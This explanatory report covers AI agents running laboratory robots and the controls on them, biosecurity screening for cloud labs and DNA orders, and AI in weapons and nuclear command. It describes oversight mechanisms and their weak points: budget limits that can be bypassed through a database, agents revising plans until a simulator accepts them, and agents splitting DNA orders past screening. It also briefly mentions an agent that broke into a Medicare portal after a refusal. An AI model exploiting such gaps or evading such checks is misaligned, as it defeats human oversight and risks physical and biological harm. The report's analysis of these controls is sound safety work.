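In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) points out that both parts are necessary. A pipetting robot doesn't adapt if a person chooses its experiments, and software that chooses experiments can't act physically if a person performs every step. Customers of a cloud laboratory use such equipment remotely by submitting experiments as code.

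The best-known early agent of this kind is Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and learned a cloud laboratory's command language from the documentation. It also planned and ran two standard types of carbon-coupling reaction on a small pipetting robot, though people still moved the plates between machines.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a far larger run, in which they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and the best one made the protein for 40% less than the previous record low. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out, and staff prepared and loaded the reagents. The announcement also advertised both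 companies' products, since OpenAI sells access to the model and Ginkgo sells access to the laboratory.

Investors expect laboratory agents to do much more than they have so far. According to a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*), the start-up Lila Sciences has raised roughly $500 million to build robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs has raised $300 million. The US National Science Foundation is funding a network of cloud laboratories. Yet the roadmap found no verified case, as of July 2026, of an agent that made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from start to finish. In the discoveries by language-model agents that have held up best, people chose the problem and ran the physical experiments.

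### Accidents and misuse

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety limits in self-driving laboratories, lists several kinds of accidents that such laboratories have reported, but gives no dates or places. Reactions overheated under conditions that an AI had recommended, robots collided with objects their sensors had missed, and a mix-up brought incompatible chemicals together. The harm from such accidents usually stays in or near the room, and the laboratory has strong reasons to prevent them. The useful limits here are on temperatures, pressures, distances and quantities.

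In cases of misuse, someone intends the harm, and the victims may live on another continent. The robots work properly and every temperature stays in range, so equipment safeguards do not prevent the harm. A centrifuge's lid switch, for example, works the same way whatever is in the tubes. To prevent misuse, a laboratory has to know who is giving the instructions and what the product could do.

The two risks overlap when a dangerous pathogen escapes by accident. In other cases, a laboratory can handle one well and the other badly. The best-documented agent of 2026 has careful limits on how it uses its instrument but no limits on hazardous chemistry.

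### The Toronto agent

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that operates a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them largely by mass. The agent had to find out which of six oxidants, at which of four doses, turned the most starting material into an organic dye. With four controls, that made 28 samples, each in its own well on a plastic plate. Measuring a sample means injecting a tiny amount of it into the instrument.

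A researcher controls what the agent may do by setting the "Agent execution" switch in the project's chat room and by approving campaigns. A campaign is a series of measurements with a stated objective, method, injection volume, list of wells and maximum number of injections. The agent drafts the campaign and the researcher approves it once.

| Action | Switch off | Switch on | Switch on and campaign approved |
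|---|---|---|---|
| Read records, analyse data, search the literature, fill in forms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register a plate, submit a single injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choose and submit a series of injections | No | No | Within the approved limits |
| Approve a campaign, exceed its injection budget, delete records, alter the log of its own actions | No | No | No |

When the switch is off, the agent can still fill in an injection form for a person to submit. Once a campaign is approved, the agent doesn't need permission for each injection. It picks a well, waits for the result, interprets it and picks another. In the physical experiment, the longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

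The prohibitions in the last row support each other. An agent that could approve its own campaign could give itself a larger budget, and if it could also alter its log, it could hide the increase.

The emergency stop removes the agent's ability to act, blocks further submissions, and prevents new results from restarting the agent until a person releases the stop. It doesn't interrupt an injection that has already started. By then the instrument's own controller is running the job, and Liu and colleagues leave operations in progress to the laboratory's equipment. Letting the injection finish is also sensible here, because the separation takes seven minutes and uses a fifth of a microlitre of sample, and stopping halfway would probably waste the measurement. A heated reactor would need its own stop button, because stopping the agent would leave the heater on.

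### What happened when it ran

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main chat room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Three were repeats of an identical call, three were for wells already in the queue, two clashed with another session on the instrument, and two tried to create a campaign that already existed. One came when the queue was full, and one when the execution switch was still off. In that last case, the agent posted a request in the chat room and waited for the researcher. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had responded very differently to a refusal, but a single response is weak evidence of how the laboratory agent would behave under more pressure.

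The overall refusal rate was low, at 12 of 465 calls, but most calls only read or analysed something. The agent submitted 31 injections, and ten of the refusals came while it was trying to submit wells. If each injection took one call, about a quarter of its attempts to use the instrument failed. The refusals usefully kept order in a shared queue, but none prevented anything dangerous, so they are little evidence of how the design would cope with an agent that was trying to cause harm.

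The scientific result was sound. Potassium permanganate produced the most dye, and the best samples from the next three oxidants gave only 7% to 8% as much. A separate analysis in the manufacturer's software gave the same result, and three organic chemists accepted the agent's identification of the product. The agent also noticed two samples that had probably failed during preparation. People had prepared all the samples by hand, including the pipetting and filtering.

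Because the researcher had asked for every well to be measured, the experiment couldn't show how well the agent chooses samples when it has only a few injections. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards in 23 campaigns with Claude Opus 5, using a simulated instrument that returned the stored result for whichever well the agent picked. With one or two injections, the agent never found the best sample. With four it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it succeeded every time. It typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for picking at random.

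As the paper acknowledges, random picking is an easy standard to beat, because a chemist or a conventional optimisation program would also have done better than chance. More surprisingly, in the one campaign with a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st injection. This single result may be a fluke, but it suggests that a limit can change how an agent works as well as how much it does.

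### Two weak points in the limits

About 20 minutes after approving the physical campaign, the researcher asked for full coverage of the plate and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the campaign's database record, bypassing the approval step. The campaign then used 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough. No harm resulted, but the episode shows that the limit is only as secure as the access controls on the database that stores it. A laboratory that copies this design should include a way to amend limits through the approval step, because otherwise researchers will work around it.

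The second weakness is where the checks run. According to the paper, the software that runs the agent checks the execution switch, the emergency stop, the approved wells and the budget. A separate service on the instrument's own computer checks that the method is approved, that nobody else is using the instrument and that the queue has room. The paper doesn't suggest that this service also counts injections. If it doesn't, an agent that reached the instrument's computer by another route could exceed its budget while using an approved method. Liu and colleagues make this harder by allowing only one route from the laboratory's server to that computer. A second count at the instrument would make it harder still and would take very little effort to add.

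Nobody used the emergency stop during the experiment, so it remains untested in operation. A larger gap, according to the paper, is that its checks are "operational rather than chemical", so they establish whether an injection is within budget but do not assess whether the sample might explode.

### Operating limits that software can check

*Safe-SDL* notes that an AI can write a protocol that is correct in form but physically dangerous. It therefore proposes defining the limits within which a laboratory may operate as conditions that software can test. In a chemistry laboratory, the pressure in a vessel might have to stay below 80% of its bursting pressure, and any two materials that touch would have to be on a list of compatible pairs. In a biology laboratory at the second of four safety levels, the air pressure in the room would have to stay below the pressure outside, so that air leaks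 inwards.

Staying inside the region is harder than describing it, because a hot reactor can't cool instantly. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses control barrier functions, a form of runtime assurance in which the permitted rate of change shrinks as the system approaches a limit. For temperature, the rule is

d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ*(*T*max − *T*),

where *T* is the temperature, *T*max is the highest safe temperature, and *γ* sets how cautiously the controller behaves. Suppose that *T*max is 80 degrees and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. At 30 degrees the reactor may warm by up to 5 degrees a minute. At 70 degrees it may warm by only 1 degree a minute, and at 79 by a tenth of a degree. If an agent asks for 3 degrees a minute, the controller grants this at 30 degrees but cuts it to 1 at 70. It makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule, so it leaves safe commands alone.

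The rule works only if the controller can change the temperature enough. Once someone has poured in a catalyst, the reaction may produce heat faster than any cooling system can remove it, whatever the controller commands. For steps like this, *Safe-SDL* adds checks before the equipment moves. The software records the agent's request, locks the equipment involved, simulates the whole step, and tests the simulated path against the limits. The equipment acts only if the path passes, and sensors then confirm the result. After a failure, someone has to investigate the cause before the laboratory can resume, so an agent cannot keep retrying until something passes.

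In the paper's example, an agent proposes adding all the catalyst at once. The software rejects this because the simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 degrees. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software accepts.

*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or report any measurements. The paper contains no experiments. It relies on other researchers' tests, in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards, and on descriptions of existing systems. The main system is UniLabOS, a laboratory operating system that two of the *Safe-SDL* researchers helped to develop. The tests are a good reason to want limits, but they can't show that these particular limits work. The paper leaves results from real deployments to future versions.

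Its rule for granting more autonomy is also rather lenient. A laboratory could let a system work without continuous supervision, typically after hundreds of successful operations. Three hundred operations without a failure would show only that the true failure rate is probably below 1%, which is weak assurance for a reactor that runs every day.

### A trial with dye and water

Google researchers have since tried similar limits on a real machine. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes VERID, a system that keeps a detailed virtual copy of a pipetting robot and everything on its deck. Before the robot moves, VERID runs the agent's instructions on the copy and rejects any that would cause a collision, overfill a well or draw from an empty one.

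In one trial, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye at once. The simulation blocked the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips. This avoided a crash but spoiled the measurements, because the seven tips picked up a film of dye that washed off in the next step and added about 41% to the intended amount. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, looked faulty because it alone delivered the right amount. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip kept dry.

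In another trial, the agent's diluted samples were far too concentrated. The agent suspected poor mixing, but a person had to watch the video to find the cause. The pipette tips had been working at the bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, and some had pressed against the floor and become partly blocked. The protocol had passed in simulation because the simulation tracks volumes and distances but not how liquids settle.

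These trials support only the conclusion that a simulation can stop a robot from attempting the physically impossible. VERID also has rules against combining hazardous chemicals, but the trials used dye and water, so they didn't test whether those rules would block a dangerous mixture. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents are good at exploiting flaws in how a task is set up. An agent that keeps revising its plan until the simulation accepts it may end up with a safe plan, or with one whose danger the simulation misses, and better simulation may make this problem less visible.

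### Customer screening by cloud laboratories

None of these checks would stop a customer who wants to make something harmful with equipment that is working properly. A cloud laboratory makes this easier to attempt, because the customer doesn't need a laboratory of their own, manual skill or colleagues who might ask questions. According to studies cited by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots perform it in another.

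The obvious safeguard is for the laboratory to vet its customers, as banks must. Before opening an account, it would confirm a customer's identity and institution and ask what the work is for. It would then compare each experiment with that stated purpose and send any that didn't fit to a staff biologist. Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial provider, already authenticates its users and checks their commands against authorised types of experiment, according to *Safe-SDL*. Those checks protect against intruders, but they don't establish that the account's rightful owner has good intentions.

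Screening is harder when customers use agents. If a university biologist passes the checks and then connects an agent to her account, the laboratory has vetted her but takes its instructions from software that is vulnerable to prompt injection. The account should identify the agent separately, and the laboratory should have a person to call when a request looks odd. If the agent answers the laboratory's questions itself, those questions are much less useful, because it can write a plausible research purpose for almost any request.

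Cloud laboratories have little legal obligation to do any of this. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that current biosecurity policy doesn't address the danger of combining capable models with laboratories that people can use remotely. US rules on who may handle the most dangerous pathogens would apply to a cloud laboratory that stored them, but not to most of its ordinary work. The studies that the roadmap cites propose a security consortium of cloud laboratories that would agree on common checks. The roadmap sets a target of about a year for screening at the point where digital designs become physical. A voluntary consortium would help with customers who approach several reputable laboratories in turn, but less with a laboratory that declines to join.

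### Screening orders for DNA

The model for that consortium is the industry that makes DNA to order. Most researchers who need a new DNA sequence send it to a supplier as text and receive the molecule in the post. A careful supplier compares the text with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for any worrying sequence. Many large suppliers have voluntarily made these checks since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

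The US has moved towards making screening compulsory but has not yet done so. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but it missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers.

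A condition on federal funding doesn't apply to a private buyer or to a supplier with no federally funded customers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would go further by having the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen. The bill would apply to companies that provide synthetic DNA, so it probably wouldn't cover a cloud laboratory that only runs experiments. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues still described screening at the boundary between digital design and physical execution as "largely voluntary".

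Suppliers can screen only the orders they receive, so if a customer divides a purchase among several companies, each sees a part that may look harmless. In 2023, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, by ordering fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 sent them. Fragments are far from a working virus, but the result suggests that voluntary screening worked less well in practice than intended.

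An agent could split an order without anyone intending to evade the checks. If a laboratory asks an agent to buy 20 pieces of DNA as cheaply and quickly as possible, the agent may well use four suppliers because each has the best price for some of the pieces. No supplier then sees the whole design, and the scientist may not notice that the order was divided.

The scientist's own institution is well placed to see the separate orders together, because it pays all the invoices. It could require its agents to send every DNA order through one purchasing system, which would screen the combined list and hold it until a named person approves. This would work against careless agents, agents that outsiders have hijacked, and employees acting alone, but not against a customer who controls the institution or has invented it.

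For those customers, suppliers would have to compare orders with one another. The AI Action Plan called for a way to share information about suspicious customers. Sharing the sequences themselves is more sensitive, because they may be a company's most valuable secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening service, uses cryptography to let a supplier check a single order without revealing the sequence. Combining orders across competitors would need further work and a trusted operator.

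Screening DNA orders leaves two other gaps. Delley and colleagues note that AI can design sequences that function like a dangerous one but resemble it only slightly, so a comparison with known pathogens may miss them. Screening would have to predict what a sequence does, which is harder and will produce more false alarms. A laboratory can also make its own DNA, leaving no order to screen. Delley and colleagues propose extending VERID to recognise protocols for making DNA and refer them for screening, but they haven't built this extension yet.

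### Which laboratories would notice

Suppose a country adopted strict limits. A person would have to approve each campaign, any change to it, and any purchase of DNA by an agent. Cloud laboratories would have to identify their customers, and no agent could open a store of dangerous pathogens.

| Deployment | Effect |
|---|---|
| Agent reads papers and analyses results | None |
| Agent chooses measurements of samples that people have prepared, as in Toronto | Almost none, since a researcher already approves each campaign |
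| Agent tests thousands of mixtures of approved reagents, as at Ginkgo | A short delay, with one approval for each round |
| Agent designs DNA and has it made | Slower, because a person approves the purchase and the supplier screens it |
| Agent tries unfamiliar reactions in large amounts or at high pressure | Much slower, because each step needs an expert's assessment |
| Agent sends experiments to a cloud laboratory for an unidentified customer | Stopped |
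| Agent can retrieve dangerous pathogens from storage | Stopped |

Researchers can reasonably object to a stricter version, in which a person approves every experiment. In Toronto, the instrument would have stood idle for most of those eight and a half hours, and a tired researcher with a queue of routine requests would soon have approved them without looking. Liu and colleagues chose one approval per campaign so that people would focus on exceptional decisions. That choice seems right for measurements of a fifth of a microlitre. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose as a general rule that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should grow only as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

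Another objection is that approvals would delay experiments, which are already the slow part of science. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to produce ideas at almost no cost while experiments remain expensive. But one approval adds little delay to a reaction that takes 16 hours, as Toronto's did. And when agents propose more experiments than a laboratory can run, somebody has to choose among them anyway, so a safety review at that point adds little time.

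The hardest objection to answer is that limits based on known behaviour confine agents to known science. *Safe-SDL* concedes that fixed limits restrict the exploration that people build these laboratories to do. Nobody can reliably simulate a reaction that nobody has run, so a strict simulation check would tend to block the most interesting experiments. In chemistry, a reasonable solution is to limit the quantity and let the agent choose the reaction. Toronto's mixtures were a fifth of a millilitre, too little to release much heat even if the chemistry had gone badly wrong. The same approach fails for organisms that reproduce, because even a virus sample that is too small to see can start an epidemic.

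## Agents in weapons systems

Armed forces can give an AI agent four kinds of access.

1. With access to intelligence data, the agent can search and summarise material such as drone footage, satellite images and intercepted calls.
2. With access to target nomination, it can propose a building, vehicle or person for attack, or reorder the list that officers work through.
3. With access to weapon release, it can send the command that fires a missile or drops a bomb.
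4. With access to nuclear command, it can affect whether and how a country uses nuclear weapons, for example by assessing a warning of attack or transmitting an order.

Most existing and proposed rules deal with weapon release or nuclear launch. But a rule on one kind of access does not restrict the others, and an agent with only the first two kinds can contribute to a wrongful killing.

A strike in Iran in early 2026 may be an example. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that a missile attack on a school near a military base killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Some suspected Claude, which the US military used on the first day of the campaign. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, put much more of the blame on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and evaluating targets,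 and on the officials behind it. He argued that Maven relied on old information, because the school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016.

If Baker is right, the fault was in the data and the target nomination. Requiring a person to authorise every strike would not have saved the school unless that person also checked how old the information was.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

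The main US rule on weapon release is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that their commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't specify which levels are appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't have to include manual control of it.

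Suppose a commander launches a munition that circles over a ten-kilometre square for half an hour and dives on any air-defence radar that switches on. The directive can permit this even though the commander chose only the area, the period and the type of target, and nobody approved the attack on the particular radar the munition selected.

The directive's requirements mostly concern design and testing. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. It has to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent. This is more like vetting a new employee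 than like a policy enforcement point, because officials approve a type of weapon in advance and nobody has to check each use.

The directive also applies only to weapons. Software that searches intelligence or proposes targets doesn't engage anything, so it needs no such review.

### The 2026 memorandum and the targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote its instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". According to AP, the memorandum also acknowledged the need for oversight of autonomous weapons and ordered an updated directive that takes account of AI's growing capabilities. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to produce the update.

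No updated directive was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it had approved another major policy in April without disclosing it.

Bloomberg News reviewed the doctrine by which the US military chooses its targets and described it in a June report that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. According to the chapter, the military is expected to move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

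The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same day, it announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster while keeping human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

The Pentagon's reply described what it does now, and the doctrine chapter covers what it may do later, so the two don't contradict each other. Still, the change the chapter anticipates is large, because an officer who only monitors has to notice a mistaken strike in time to stop it.

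The doctrine also has reservations about this. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI has influenced, but doesn't provide them. Those guidelines might belong in the new version of Directive 3000.09, which would first have to settle what it covers. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

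### Proposals in Congress

Congress could write the rules into law so that the Pentagon couldn't revise them on its own. It would usually do this through the annual defence authorisation act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the 2027 act in June.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its action, and take manual control if something failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. After a strike like the one on the Iranian school, investigators could use such records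 to find which piece of information was out of date.

The draft puts the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that these systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the tests might not be thorough even if the law required them.

Senator Mark Kelly contributed an amendment that would turn the 2023 directive into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that it would effectively override the president's memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That seems too strong, because although the amendment would stop the Pentagon from weakening the directive, the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and making it law wouldn't change that. The committee's additions give a person the means to watch and stop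 the weapon. An agent that initiates strikes under human monitoring, as envisaged in the new doctrine, could satisfy them.

In early December 2026, none of this was law. The House passed its version of the act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate had not debated its version because a vote to begin debate failed in July. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text in late November. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* says party leaders were considering attaching the act to a government funding bill to help both pass.

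If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress starts again. The AI provisions might well return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, the senator in line to chair the committee, co-wrote the bill that most of the provisions are based on.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is buying autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The next day, the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028 (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Rules will be harder to apply if they come after the equipment, because a way for humans to intervene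 or a log of targets is much cheaper to design in than to add later.

### Nuclear command

Governments agree more readily about nuclear launch than about any other military use of AI. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not binding and gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance.

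The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

The military loses little from a ban on agents making nuclear launch decisions. Even when a president decides alone, officers must carry out the order, and the two-person rule already keeps any one of them from launching. Nobody has made a persuasive case that using an agent to save a few seconds at that stage would be worth the risk.

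The decision also depends on what the president hears beforehand, which the ban doesn't cover. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which had been caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. If an AI agent had combined the satellite data with other intelligence and written him a confident summary, a person would still have made the decision, but he would have had less reason to doubt the warning. If the agent had used several reports based on the same satellites, he might also have mistaken them for independent confirmation.

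Target nomination also remains open to AI agents. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June that would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left the ban out of its draft. An agent could therefore still help prepare the attack options presented to a president. With perhaps ten minutes to decide, a president will probably choose one of those options, so whoever or whatever drafted them has considerable influence over the decision.

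A narrower access restriction would help with the warning problem. An agent could read the sensor data and give its assessment in a separate channel, which officers would see only after making their own assessment. It would not have permission to alter or filter the sensor reports. This would take some extra time, but it keeps the agent's errors from hiding the evidence needed to detect them.

### The UN talks

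Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference in Geneva again stopped short of negotiating a ban. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Their experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

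About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations without success.

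The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

Both descriptions are fair, but the ICRC's is more relevant to the next two years, when countries will be deploying these weapons without any treaty specifically about them. A General Assembly majority could in principle negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty without the countries that build the most advanced ones would likewise not bind them, though it might make using the weapons less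 respectable.

The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This is stricter than requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it rules out some weapons however carefully a commander uses them. A country could still let an agent nominate people for attack, as long as a person then released the weapon.

### A supplier's limits

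A company that sells a model to an armed force can try to restrict the model's use by contract. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which used its Claude models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons.

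After talks broke down, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of defence work. He signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

Anthropic argues that its technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that a person should make the final decision to use force, and that the government punished it for saying so. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in an October filing. They argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before doing the required review, and that developers will not build in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them over any safeguard it dislikes.

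The Pentagon responds that the government should make decisions about lawful military operations, and that a commander can't depend on software whose maker might prevent it from working. This worry can arise even if Anthropic has no bad intent.

The courts have split on the two designations. In August a California judge found one invalid and ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority wrote that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, denied that the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according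 to a news story quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling, the latest on the merits, lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

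Much of the dispute concerns how a supplier's limits work. A contract term doesn't physically prevent a prohibited use. If the Pentagon broke the term, Anthropic would have to detect the breach on classified networks it may have little ability to observe, then go to court or stop supplying the model. The judges were troubled by a different measure, training the model to refuse. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after it was deployed. The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

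The Pentagon's position rests on the reasonable principle that whoever has to answer for an action should control the limits on it. US trading rules require a broker to have direct and exclusive control of the limits on its customers' orders because the broker is responsible for those orders. A military commander has to answer for a strike, and so has a similar claim to control the limits on the software involved. But someone else wrote and enforces the broker's rule. If the Pentagon alone sets the limits on its agents, it can also remove them, and the directive that currently contains them is up for revision by the Pentagon itself. This supports legislation more than it supports leaving the limits to suppliers, whom the Pentagon can replace with less strict competitors.

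Anthropic's two terms were also narrow. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the US military used Claude in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in Iran. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows the military to use the model to analyse intelligence and help choose targets for weapons that people fire.

### Three test cases

The main rules and proposals reach different kinds of access.

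| Rule or proposal | Intelligence data | Target nomination | Weapon release | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No limit | No limit | Review of most types of autonomous weapon | No specific limit |
| Senate committee's draft | Some protection against domestic surveillance | Records of how a system selects targets | Supervision and a means of stopping the weapon | No AI in a launch decision |
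| Biden-Xi statement | No limit | No limit | No limit | Human control of the decision to use weapons |
| The ICRC's proposed treaty | No limit | No limit | Some weapons banned, others restricted | No specific limit |
| Anthropic's two terms | No mass surveillance | No limit | No fully autonomous weapons | No specific limit |

Missile defence is the hardest case for anyone who wants a person to approve every shot. A ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With the radar at a height of *h*₁ metres and the missile at *h*₂, that happens at a distance in kilometres of roughly

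4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

A radar 20 metres up can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometres. At 900 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in 31 seconds. If the radar needs ten seconds to confirm the track and the interceptor needs ten to fly out to a safe distance, the crew has about 11 seconds to decide. If six missiles arrive together, the crew has less than two seconds for each, which is too little time to make a judgement.

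People also become less reliable when they are rushed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was diving towards them, but the ship's system showed it climbing. Automatic classification can also fail. In 2003 a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

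The better time for human judgment is before the attack. A captain can switch on the automatic mode for a dangerous hour, limit it to objects heading for the ship above a certain speed, and switch it off when airliners are near. Directive 3000.09 allows this and exempts such defences from senior review if an operator supervises them. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a separate bill in Congress, also has an exemption for missile defence. Any such exemption should depend on the target, not the launcher, because some interceptors, including the US Navy's SM-6, can also sink ships.

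The software that fires in these seconds is conventional, and a language model would be too slow. An AI agent is more likely to advise the captain on the threat. It should not have permission to change the defence system's mode, because an agent that misread a news report could then put a ship into automatic fire beside a busy air route.

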